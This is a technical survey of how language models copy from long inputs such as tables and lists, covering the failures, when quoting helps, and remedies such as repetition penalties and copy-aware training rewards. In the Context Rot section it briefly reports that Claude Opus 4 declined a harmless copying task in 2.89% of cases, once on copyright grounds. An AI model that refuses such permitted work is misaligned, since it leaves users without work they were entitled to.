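All five models scored between a quarter and two fifths lower on the longest tables than on the shortest. Each question appears at only one length, so part of the drop may come from harder questions about the longer tables. Without the tables, the scores of three models fell from 42–55 to 7–11, so the models did rely on the tables.

No format was best for every model. JSON was the worst for GPT-4o and the best for Qwen2.5-7B, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well with all seven formats. Some formats also use more tokens for the same rows, so input length may partly explain any effect of format.

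Format seems to matter less for newer models, at least with smaller tables. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked models 700 questions about tables written in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. GPT-5.2 scored about 57% to 58% and Gemini 3 Flash about 65% to 66%, each varying by less than one percentage point between formats. These scores are low partly because half of the questions were chosen from those that the two models together had answered correctly at most half the time in a preliminary test. Format still mattered for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, which scored 51% with HTML and 47% with Markdown.

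### Do models echo whole tables?

*TABVERSE* comes closest to reporting this failure directly. One of the model failures Ahsan and colleagues list is outputting a full Markdown table when the question calls for a single answer. This shows that the failure happens, but not how common it is or whether it becomes more common as tables get longer.

Some of Ahsan and colleagues' scores may be indirect evidence that models repeat tables. With HTML tables, the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL exactly matched the correct answer on 45% of questions, compared with 53% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Much of this gap disappeared under a looser matching rule, so the researchers suspect that the larger model often found the answer but presented it in the wrong form. A model that printed the whole table would fail an exact match but could pass a looser one, because the table contains the right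 answer. The same is true of a model that answered in a full sentence, and we can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

*LongTableBench* has a similar limitation. A model that returned the whole table would get a low F1 score because most of the cells would be wrong, but a model that named one wrong cell would also score badly. To measure table echoes, researchers would have to ask questions with short answers about tables of different lengths, then check how much of each table the model reproduced.

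### Listing entries instead of selecting them

The best evidence that models list entries when they should be choosing among them comes from a JPMorgan study. In *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts*, Gupta, Sharma and Zhao (2024) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo long lists of financial news headlines, each with an ID number. The lists ranged from 116 headlines, or 4,000 tokens, to 4,010 headlines, which filled the models' 128,000-token context window.

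The models had to return the IDs of all headlines that met a condition. The four tasks were to find headlines about a certain company, headlines since a certain date, headlines about a company since a date, and headlines that expressed a certain sentiment about a company. In the tests that had a right answer, between one and ten headlines qualified. Near misses made up 10% to 20% of each list, which would be roughly 400 to 800 headlines in the longest lists.

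With 128,000 tokens, GPT-4-Turbo gave degenerate responses in 4% of cases when it only had to find a company, and in 42% when it also had to judge the sentiment. In these responses, the model repeated itself or counted through the article IDs in order. GPT-4o gave degenerate responses less often.

Gupta and colleagues used the same lists of headlines for both tasks, so only the difficulty of the question changed between the 4% and 42% results, not the input length or the number of similar entries. Judging sentiment was hard for GPT-4-Turbo even on short inputs, where its F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.79 for recognising companies and 0.59 for recognising companies and sentiment together.

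The model may have listed IDs because it could not tell which headlines qualified. That would resemble Fang's explanation that models copy repetitively when they fail to pick out the key evidence. Gupta and colleagues left the cause to future work. They also reported repetition and counting as one figure, so it is unclear how many of the 42% were lists of IDs.

Counting through IDs is also an unusual kind of copying. The numbers appear in that order in the input, but with a headline between each one and the next. A model that has written "0, 1, 2, 3" can continue with 4 without using the list. The response may therefore begin by copying the input and then continue from the model's own output, like the loop of one repeated word in the word-list task.

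Recall, the share of correct headlines that a model finds, can make an answer that lists every ID look perfect. If five of the 4,010 headlines qualify and a model lists every ID, its recall is 100%, but only about 0.1% of the IDs it lists are correct and its F1 score is about 0.002. Gupta and colleagues criticised earlier studies of long inputs for reporting only recall.

Even when the models did not break down, they became much less accurate as the input grew. GPT-4o's F1 score for finding a company fell from 0.99 with 4,000 tokens to 0.4 with 128,000. On the tasks with two conditions, performance dropped almost to zero beyond 32,000 tokens. When no headline qualified, GPT-4-Turbo correctly returned an empty list on the easy task but struggled to do so on the hard one. These results come from two models from 2024, and current models may handle the same lists far better.

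### Suggesting an item that the list already contains

Sileo gave models lists of 16 to 1,024 items in random order, told them to reply with only the missing item, and measured how often they returned an item already in the list. Some lists contained whole numbers with one left out, written either as digits or as English words. Others came from a real user of a film-rating site who had watched more than 2,048 films.

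The repetition rate is the share of replies that are already in the list. With numbers, it is closely tied to accuracy. If a list contains every number from 1 to 1,024 except one, every wrong answer in that range is a repetition, so even a random guess would almost always count as one. Films are a better test of whether the list itself makes the model repeat items, because thousands of films are not in the list.

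In July 2024, Sileo tested whether six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, could find the number missing from a list. Most did so fairly reliably when the list had fewer than 128 items. Beyond 256 items, repetition rates rose sharply and accuracy fell in all six. When models were asked to suggest films, repetition also increased with the number of films listed, so users who described their taste in more detail risked getting less useful suggestions.

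Sileo trained Llama-3-8B to find missing numbers, using 500 lists of fewer than 256 numbers. The model got better at this for lists of that size, but the improvement did not carry over to longer lists or other kinds of item, so it probably hadn't learned a general way to check whether an item was new. Sileo describes the training experiments as limited, and more varied training might have worked better.

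The same model did much better when Sileo named an item and asked whether it was in the list. It answered at least 75% of these questions correctly with lists of up to 512 numbers, where guessing would get 50%. When given a number, the model can search the list for it, but to suggest a missing item, it has to come up with a candidate and check it against the whole list before writing anything. Sileo attributes the still modest result on such a simple question to how similar the items are.

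Sileo's explanation has changed somewhat since the first version of the paper in 2024, where he argued that a model forms an internal representation of its answer and has to move it away from every item in the list, and that it has too few layers to do this for a long list. The version published in December 2025 adds pictures of attention in a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it checked whether a number was in a list. Attention concentrated on the number if it was there and otherwise spread across the list, as if the model were still searching. Sileo concludes that this search becomes overloaded in long lists, hence the term "attention overflow".

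The pictures fit his explanation, but they come from the yes-or-no question, and he did not test whether spreading attention causes repetition. His instructions also ruled out reasoning before the answer. A model that can write a reasoning trace could sort the numbers or check candidates one at a time, so these results may not apply to current reasoning models.

### Losing one's place while copying

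Sometimes a model has to reproduce part of a table, for example to turn a column of measurements into code for a chart. It can lose its place while copying, especially when values repeat.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Some strings were random, some were made of long blocks that each repeated one letter, and some repeated a single letter throughout. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on the repetitive ones, writing far too many letters, stopping too early or returning nothing. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 block strings, but never for a random string.

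In the explanation Guo and colleagues propose, a model copies random text by finding where the last few letters it wrote occur in the original, then writing what comes next. This works because those letters usually occur in only one place. In a string of 300 b's, every place looks the same. The model can always predict that the next letter is b, but the preceding letters don't show whether it has written 200 of them or 300, so it needs another way to track its position and stop at the right point.

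They also proved that certain simplified models cannot do this for long runs. These models get information about position only from an adjustment to attention that stops changing beyond a certain distance. As the model reads a run of identical tokens, it adds up identical contributions, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, the sum eventually stops changing. Similarly, 1,000 + 1 is still 1,000 when rounded to three significant digits. Once the sum stops changing, the model makes the same prediction after 5,000 b's as after 5,001, so if it reaches the last b without a mistake, it will go on writing b.

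The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the method most leading models use to represent position, but small RoPE models that Guo's team trained had similar trouble. With strings of about 2,000 letters, the longest in their training data, the models copied 97% of random strings correctly but only 26% of those made of a single letter. The 26% figure is a rough estimate because it averages three training runs with very different results.

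To test the role of position more directly, the team gave a small model a way to count from the start of the string. Four parts of the model tracked the remainders when the position is divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13, with one part for each divisor. At position 100, the remainders are 0, 2, 1 and 9. That combination next occurs at position 5,105, because 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. The model copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters correctly and did almost as well up to 5,000. At 5,008 letters, just after the remainders start to repeat, its accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. This is good evidence that the small model used position to copy, but it doesn't show how much the leading models rely on position.

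*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* reports related experiments from June 2026 and gives a similar explanation. In its clearest test, every string was 1,000 letters long. The researchers made each string by repeating a short block of a's and b's, then changing some letters at random. When they changed fewer letters, more exact repetitions remained, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copied the string correctly less often. Because every string had the same length, the drop in accuracy must come from the repetition.

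Another of its tests is closer to working with tables. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, received 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements and had to rewrite them as a Python list. The measurements came from simulated oscillations, so the same sequence of at most ten values kept repeating. The models often failed, and they failed more often on longer lists. A single wrong or missing value counted as failure, so a model that got each value right with a probability of 99.9% would still fail on about 39% of lists of 500. This standard is strict, but one missing value can matter to someone who wants to plot the data or calculate with it.

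The researchers suspect that models combine two ways of copying. A model can search for the position in the original that corresponds to its current position in the copy, or for a passage that matches the last few tokens. Matching is unreliable when passages repeat, and finding the position becomes harder with length, because the distance between a token and its copy depends on how long the original is. The researchers found signs of both methods in the attention of a small model they had trained, but could not inspect the leading commercial models in this way.

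Their remedy treats text as a grid, in which line breaks determine each token's row and column. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, each token is in the same column as its copy, however long the string is. The team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. On 4,000-token strings, the grid version copied 92% correctly, while an ordinary RoPE version copied none. The two teams represent position differently, but both methods helped small models copy strings much longer than those in training. Neither team has shown that its method works in a leading commercial model.

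An older test, in the database company Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), used whole words. Models had to reproduce a text of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, such as "apple", except for a single different word, such as "apples". All the models tested did worse as the text got longer. They were most likely to put the different word in the right position when it came early in the text, which fits the idea that they gradually lose track of their position.

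Many models kept writing the common word until they reached the output limit. GPT-4 Turbo tended to write too many words for inputs of 50 to 250 words, close to the right number at around 500, and too few beyond that. Some outputs stopped resembling the input altogether. Given 5,000 words that were almost all "golden", the small model Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

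A few models sometimes did not attempt the task. Claude Opus 4 declined in 2.89% of cases, sometimes because it treated the odd word as an error and once on copyright grounds, although the text was just "San Francisco" repeated 24 times with one "sf". Chroma excluded these responses from the scores. The test lengthened the input and the required output together, so it can't separate the difficulty of reading a long text from the difficulty of writing one.

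Real tables rarely contain thousands of identical words, but a column may consist mostly of zeros or "N/A". *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 had to turn a table's rows into columns. The table listed the seasons of a football club, and many neighbouring cells were the same. GPT-3.5 put some of the content in the wrong cells, a mistake that was more noticeable in tables with many identical or similar entries. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but the newer experiments with repetitive strings suggest that the underlying problem has not disappeared.

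### Citing the wrong cell or skipping a row

A model may understand a table's layout and still misread the table's contents. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such mistakes data referencing errors and distinguish two types. The first is incorrect citation, where the model gives a value, row or column that doesn't match the table. The second is omitted information, where the model leaves out entries it needed to consider.

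In one example of an incorrect citation, a table lists an actress's awards by year, organisation and award. When asked for the next award after 2008, the model names the organisation, "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", instead of the award, Best Supporting Actress. In an example of an omission, the model must count the festivals that took place in October. It goes through the table row by row but skips the one dated October 23.

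Neither mistake looks like the model repeating its input. The wrong award comes straight from the table, so a check that only tests whether each phrase of the answer appears there would accept it. In the festival example, the model copied too little. It would have avoided the error by accurately restating every row before counting, so a penalty for all copying could make this kind of mistake more likely.

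The researchers, most of them at Amazon, tested nine models on questions about Wikipedia tables. This table shows the results for five of them:

| Model | Responses with a data referencing error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 57.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% | 55.7% |

Larger models made fewer errors within the Qwen3 family, but size did not predict the results across families. The type of table also mattered. Qwen3-8B made errors in 33.6% of its responses to questions about financial reports. The format had a smaller effect. Error rates on the Wikipedia questions were 14.0% for JSON, 14.3% for Markdown and 17.5% for CSV.

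Many of these errors don't show in the final answer. When Qwen3-8B made an error in responding to the Wikipedia questions, it still reached the right answer 47% of the time. On a test where it had to judge whether a scientific claim was true, the figure was 66%. A model can misread 48 as 46 and still correctly conclude that the value is above 40. But someone who uses figures from the reasoning trace, for example in a report, would repeat the mistake.

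Yang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct answers and used it to find the errors. In a manual check, about 93% of its judgements were right. That is accurate enough to show large differences, such as the one between gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout. But the judge's error rate of about 7% is higher than the 5.7% measured for gpt-oss-20b, so the exact figures for the best models are uncertain.

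The team also examined whether misreading the table causes wrong answers. They had Qwen3-8B answer each question eight times and looked at questions where only some responses contained a referencing error. On the Wikipedia tables, 64.6% of these responses were correct, compared with 70.4% when the team kept only the responses with the fewest referencing errors. This suggests that misreading caused some of the wrong answers. However, the judge had access to the right answers, so it may have checked responses with wrong answers more strictly, even though its task was only to check the use of the table.

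According to Yang and colleagues, these errors probably happen because similar rows and columns make it hard to find the right value. *MMTU* (2025), a large collection of table tasks, attributes 38% of the errors in its analysis to problems with understanding tables. In one example, a model chose the right operation for reorganising a table but applied it to the fifth column instead of the sixth because it had miscounted the columns in its reasoning.

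Reasoning models do not always detect when they have misread a table. Yang and colleagues found that once a model had misread a value, it often repeated the error later in its trace, copying from its own output instead of going back to the table, which still contained the correct value.

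## When does copying from the input help?

Copying tends to help when a model copies a short, relevant part of its input and then uses it to answer. Models trained to quote more from a document answered questions about it more accurately. In tests with long inputs, a model that first recited the key evidence regained most of the accuracy it had lost to the extra text.

### Training models to quote their sources

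Chatbots often answer questions from documents that a search system has found. If a document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model may ignore the document. Long and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called Copy-Paste, which trains models to build answers from the document's own words.

They first had DeepSeek-V3 write copy-heavy answers to each question in three ways:

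- It picked out relevant sentences and put them in a sensible order without changing them.
- It did the same but added linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- It wrote a draft, and a second copy of the model reviewed it and suggested changes. This went on for up to five rounds or until the answer reached a target score based on coverage and density.

The model also wrote three ordinary answers for comparison. Software removed candidates that scored badly for faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency. A judge model then compared the rest in pairs, checking for altered facts and false connections between facts, and the team ranked them by the results. When the team knew the correct answer, they added it to the end of the best copy-heavy response and added wrong answers to the other copy-heavy responses.

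Finally, they trained three small models to prefer the best response over the others, using only 365 questions with about five pairs of responses each.

The main test was *FaithEval*, whose documents contain deliberately false statements. A model scores a point if its answer matches the document, so accuracy measures how often the model follows the document over what it learned in training. GPT-4o scored only 47.5%.

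| Model | Best competing method | Copy-Paste |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 92.6% |

The comparison somewhat favours Copy-Paste, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from *FaithEval*, although the team tested it on the other 759 *FaithEval* questions. But the training also helped on *ConFiQA*, a separate set of questions with altered facts. After training, Llama-3-8B scored 81% to 87% on the three parts of *ConFiQA*, compared with 37% to 53% when the team only told it to rely on the document. A competing method scored 88% to 92%, but its developers had trained it on 18,000 *ConFiQA* examples.

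Trusting a false document is useful only as a test. With unaltered documents, which matter more in practice, the three models' average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. Long and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may also reproduce errors in its sources.

The evidence on fabrication comes from the copy-heavy answers that models wrote before any training. DeepSeek-V3's average faithfulness score rose from 72 out of 100 with the plain instruction to 91 with reordered sentences and 89 with reviewed drafts. Such automatic checks favour copied text, so the judge model's comparisons are more informative. In those comparisons, both kinds of copy-heavy answer beat the ordinary ones for all four models tested.

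The answers with linking sentences did worse than the ordinary ones with three of the four models, even though they were mostly copied text. A linking sentence can suggest a connection that the document doesn't make, for example that one event caused another, so an answer can be inaccurate even when the sentences it copies are accurate. The team judged the trained models by accuracy, so we don't know how much the training itself reduced fabrication.

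Copying helped, but the models also had to learn to draw a conclusion from the text they quoted. Leaving the copy-heavy responses out of the training made the models less accurate, and keeping them without adding the final answers often lowered accuracy almost to the level of the untrained model.

The benefit also depended on the document. For biomedical questions on which experts had readily agreed, training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75% with the plain instruction to 87%. For questions on which the experts had at first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. The documents for these questions may not contain a passage that settles them.

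### Long inputs hurt even when the model can find the evidence

A model must find the right passage before it can quote it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding the passage is enough to answer correctly. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In one test, the model had to recite both parts word for word, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. In a separate test, it had to solve the problem.

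The table shows the results without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B recites exactly | Llama-3.1-8B solves | Mistral-7B recites exactly | Mistral-7B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 100% → 83% | 96% → 11% | 100% → 99% | 68% → 2% |
| School mathematics | 99% → 89% | 88% → 76% | 95% → 85% | 71% → 36% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 97% → 97% | 63% → 39% | 97% → 69% | 54% → 34% |
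| Programming | 100% → 89% | 57% → 10% | 82% → 91% | 35% → 0% |

The clearest cases are those where recitation did not get worse. Llama recited the multiple-choice problems just as well with filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 percentage points. Mistral could still recite almost every list of numbers but could add up hardly any of them.

This does not prove that the models used the right evidence when solving the problems. They were directed to the evidence when asked to recite it, but had to find it themselves when solving.

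Du and colleagues therefore also tested the models without distracting text. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, Llama's accuracy on the adding task still fell by 48 points. When they then blocked the models' attention to the filler, leaving only the distance between evidence and question, Llama's accuracy on the same task fell from 97% to 47%. Distance did not explain the whole drop either, because Llama still lost up to 20 points when the spaces came before the evidence and the question directly followed it.

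Larger models did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every addition problem. On school mathematics, GPT-4o's score fell 7 points and Gemini's rose 6. These models are old, so the losses may be smaller in current ones.

The remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then give it a new prompt that contains only that copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it achieved without filler.

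GPT-4o gained less, up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents. In one example, it had to say what type of film both *500 Years Later* and *Manson* are. It copied out the two relevant entries and, with only those entries in the new prompt, correctly answered that both films are documentaries.

The improvement may come mostly from removing the long input. Du and colleagues did not report how well models do when they recite the evidence and then answer with the filler still in the input, as happens when a model quotes its input in a reasoning trace.

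### Quoting within the reasoning trace

A counting experiment in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Shan, Hu and colleagues scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked models how many there were. When the models reasoned before answering, they typically listed the records one at a time. Across 12 comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, even though the whole text was still in the input.

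The team looked inside two models to find out why. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, the relevant attention heads spread their attention over all the records, but when it wrote a list, they focused on the next record. The researchers could also determine the record count from the model's internal activity in 98% of cases when it was writing a list, compared with 46% when it was only reading the text.

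Reasoning involves more than listing, so listing may not explain the whole improvement. But key parts of the pattern also appeared when the team turned reasoning off and told the models to list the records.

Listing has its own risks, because the model can miss a record at every step. If it misses each one with probability *p*, the chance of finding all *N* is:

> (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 1%, the model would find every record 97% of the time if there were three and 82% of the time if there were 20. If a longer text raised *p* to 5%, these figures would fall to 86% and 36%. This fits the finding that accuracy still dropped in long texts, especially with many records.

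Restating a short question can help too. Hao and colleagues inserted a restatement of the question into the traces of failed attempts at school mathematics problems. This raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models, but not in a base model without reasoning training. They suggest that the restatement directs the model's attention back to the details of the problem.

This helps explain why transcribing a whole document differs from quoting a short passage. A short quotation puts the evidence next to where the model uses it, with little other text around it. A full transcription leaves the evidence surrounded by the same irrelevant text and doubles the amount the model has to process.

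### Repeating the prompt on purpose

Users can also repeat the prompt in the input, which improved accuracy in about two-thirds of Leviathan and colleagues' tests where models answered without reasoning.

Repeating the prompt works because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If a list of 50 names comes before the question "What's the 25th name?", the model processes the names before it reaches the question. In the second copy, it can process the names using the question from the first. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. Adding full stops until the prompt was equally long did not help, so the extra length was not the reason.

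The researchers designed the name task to show the effect, and gains elsewhere are often smaller. When models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often start their reasoning by restating the prompt. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) found a similar difference in Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 3.1 points on average when told to answer directly and 0.7 with default prompts. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question made no difference.

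Even when copying helps, repeating part of the prompt can work almost as well as repeating all of it. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated only the roughly 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding text. Averaged over seven tests, a small Qwen model scored 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with the full prompt repeated and 68.3% with only the selected tokens repeated. Repeating the full prompt also roughly quadruples the attention computation needed to read it, which adds a lot of computation for long documents.

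### Is this compatible with the harm from copying?

Long's results seem to contradict those of Fang and colleagues, who found that accuracy collapsed once more than 40% of a reasoning trace matched the input. After Copy-Paste training, Llama-3-8B took about 84% of the words in its responses from the document and became more accurate.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Long's coverage counts single words and Fang's overlap rate counts runs of ten tokens. The amount of matching text also differs greatly. A typical Copy-Paste response had 126 tokens, so about 100 of them matched the document. In Fang's study, the traces with the heaviest copying averaged more than 58,000 tokens. More than 40% of each matched the input, or at least 23,000 tokens on average.

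The two studies also differed in how relevant the copied text was. Long's team filtered out irrelevant responses before training, while Fang's team found, using its grounding ratio, that failed attempts contained relatively more distractor text. Fang's team also says that copying is not harmful in itself.

Long and colleagues also found a possible case of indiscriminate copying in short responses. *CoCoLex*, a method that steers a model towards the words of its source, gave Llama-3-8B 99% coverage, but only 18% of its responses on *FaithEval* contained the correct answer, compared with 37% for Copy-Paste. This evidence comes from only one model, though, and with two others *CoCoLex* did slightly better than simply instructing the model to rely on the document.

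An invented example brings the three differences together. A table lists the monthly rainfall at 500 weather stations, and each row takes 20 tokens. A user asks how much more rain fell in Skye than in Oban in June. The two relevant rows are:

| Station | May (mm) | June (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Oban | 88 | 97 |
| Skye | 104 | 121 |

The same model could respond in two ways, with a limit of 8,000 tokens on what it can write:

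| | Quotes two rows | Copies the table from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Amount copied | 40 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Relevant rows | 2 of 2 | At most 2 of 400 |
| Answer | 121 − 97 = 24 mm | None, because it reaches the limit after 400 rows |

A check for fabrication would pass both responses, because all the copied text is in the table. With a higher limit, the second response might also end with "24 mm", but only after the model had copied 250 times as much text as it needed.

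Quoting two rows is riskier in one respect, because the model may choose the wrong ones. If it quotes the row for a station called Skye North by mistake, it can still go back to the table if the table is still in the input. The model can't do this in Du's two-step method, because the second prompt contains only the quoted rows. Du and colleagues report that open models did worse with this method on the document questions when the models failed to find the right evidence.

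For a question that depends on every row, such as the average rainfall in June, quoting only two would be the mistake.

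## How can harmful copying be reduced?

The remedy with the best evidence is to train the model with a reward that penalises copying from irrelevant parts of the input. People who can't retrain a model can give it less text, use ordinary code for calculations and stop responses that keep copying, though no one seems to have tested whether these steps reduce copying. Many developers would first try a repetition penalty, but it is a poor remedy because it can push the model away from the right answer.

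### Repetition penalties

A model's probabilities for the next token come from scores, and a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Keskar and colleagues introduced it in *CTRL* (2019). They wanted to keep choosing the tokens that the model ranked highest, which works well for factual questions, without getting stuck in loops. For a positive score, the rule is:

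> new score = old score ÷ penalty

Keskar's team found that a penalty of about 1.2 worked well. They applied it to tokens the model had generated, but some software also applies it to the input. This causes trouble when the answer is in the input, as in the sales table with North, South and East. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "South", a score of 3.0, and "West", which is not in the table, a score of 2.6:

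| Candidate | In the input? | Original score | Penalty on output only | Penalty on input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | Yes | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| West | No | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

If the penalty covers the input, "West" gets the highest score, so at temperature zero the model answers with a region that doesn't exist. A longer input is more likely to contain the words needed for a correct answer.

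The same penalty may do little to stop the copying. Suppose a model is copying the table and its two leading candidates for the next token are "South" at 3.0 and "East" at 2.4. Both are in the input, so the penalty lowers their scores to 2.5 and 2.0. The model still writes "South", because dividing both scores by the same number does not change their order. With a long input, the penalty affects nearly every plausible word except the invented ones.

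*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of a similar problem. The researchers converted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads and writes single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and every common one has appeared after a few steps. The researchers tried a presence penalty, which lowers a token's score once it has appeared, and a frequency penalty, which lowers it further with each use. Neither had any effect on the model's repetition.

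### Which settings affect the input?

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a repetition penalty that covers both the input and the output. Its presence and frequency penalties cover only the output. All three are off by default.

Transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face, also applies its repetition penalty to text from the input by default. The code change *Allow Exclusion of Input IDs from RepetitionPenaltyLogitsProcessor* lets developers exempt the input, but they have to set up the penalty themselves because the option is not among the usual generation settings.

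For questions about a long document, a repetition penalty that covers only the output is safer than one that also covers the input, but it can still distort a long answer. If a frequency penalty subtracts 0.1 from a token's score for each earlier use, a comma that has appeared 50 times loses 5 points, which could spoil a list in which every item needs a comma.

Hugging Face's Transformers library has two further settings aimed at the input, described in *用于生成的工具*, a Chinese edition of its guide to text generation. One is called an encoder repetition penalty, but values above 1 make input tokens more likely, so a developer who mistook it for an ordinary repetition penalty would make copying worse. Hugging Face designed it to reduce fabrication in tasks such as summarisation. In its example, a small model has to continue "Alice and Bob. The third member's name was". Without the setting, the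 model correctly adds that the name was not mentioned. With a value of 1.2, it answers "Bob" and then repeats the sentence.

The other setting stops the model from writing any n-gram (a run of n tokens) that occurs in the prompt. In the guide's example, Alice says that she loves cats and asks what Bob loves. Without the setting, the model has Bob repeat her words, but when the setting blocks two-token runs, Bob says that his cats are very cute.

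Blocking a model from repeating any sequence of a set number of tokens from its input could stop a chatbot from echoing a remark, but it would also prevent accurate quotation. If the set number were two, the model could not write "South 55" in an answer about the sales table. If it were four, the model could copy "South 55 East" but not the 30 that follows, and it might write a false figure such as 31 instead.

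Many users will not need any of these settings. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that recent leading chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even at temperature zero, because they are better trained. This finding concerns repetition in general, and long inputs can still lead to copying in reasoning traces.

### Rewarding the right kind of copying

Fang and colleagues tried to change what models copy. Their method, called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), produced the version that solved the word-list task without transcribing the list. During training, each response receives this score:

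> reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with key evidence − 0.3 × overlap with distractor text

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term rewards the model for using text from the key evidence in its reasoning, and the third penalises it for using text from elsewhere in the input. Both overlaps are measured as the rate of shared 3-grams, between 0 and 1. A 3-gram that occurs in both the key evidence and the rest of the input does not count towards the penalty, so the model can name a relevant quantity without being penalised even if it also appears in a distractor.

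Four invented responses show how the terms combine:

| Response | Overlap with key evidence | Overlap with distractor text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, mostly relevant quotations | 40% | 10% | 1 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 1.01 |
| Right answer, mostly irrelevant copying | 10% | 70% | 1 + 0.01 − 0.21 = 0.80 |
| Wrong answer, mostly relevant quotations | 40% | 10% | 0 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 |
| Wrong answer, mostly irrelevant copying | 10% | 70% | 0 + 0.01 − 0.21 = −0.20 |

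A right answer always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so selective quotation cannot make up for a wrong answer.

The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, they get the same accuracy score, so training on accuracy alone can't favour any of them. GEAR still favours the responses that used the right part of the input, which may especially help on hard problems.

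To calculate the reward, the researchers had to know which parts of each input were key evidence. Their 3,200 training problems came from three sources:

- 1,000 arithmetic problems came from *GSM-Infinite*.
- 1,000 questions came from PhantomWiki, a program that writes encyclopedias about fictional people and places. Answering often requires combining facts from several articles.
- 1,200 questions were about real documents from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text.

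For the first two sources, the programs that wrote the problems recorded where the evidence was. For the web documents, the team split each document into chunks of 1,024 characters, picked one to three at random, and had a language model write a question answerable from those chunks. A model then answered the question from the same chunks alone, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched.

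This avoids labelling by hand, but the check only confirms that the chosen chunks are enough to answer the question. If another part of the document also contains the answer, the reward treats that part as distractor text and penalises the model for quoting it.

### Did the training work?

The team trained three Qwen3.5 models on inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They compared GEAR with the same training using only the accuracy score. This table gives average scores on long-input tests that were not part of the training:

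| Model | Maximum input (tokens) | Before training | Accuracy only | GEAR | Gain over accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32,000 | 68.7 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 32,000 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | 75.2 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 128,000 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 128,000 | 65.6 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 128,000 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 2.1 |

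GEAR had the highest average in every row of the results table, but ordinary training on accuracy accounted for most of the improvement. For the 9B model with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, that training added 9.8 points and GEAR added another 2.8.

GEAR training carries over to inputs several times longer than those the models trained on. Fang and colleagues also conclude that GEAR helps more as inputs get longer, but it is less clear that this always holds. Their 128,000-token average includes a fifth test, AA-LCR, whose inputs were all too long for the shorter setting, so the two averages are not fully comparable. On the four tests in both averages, the gain grows from 2.8 to about 3.6 points for the 9B model and from 2.1 to 2.7 for the 35B model, but shrinks from 1.5 to 0.9 for the 27B model.

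The team measured copying in the 35B model with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens:

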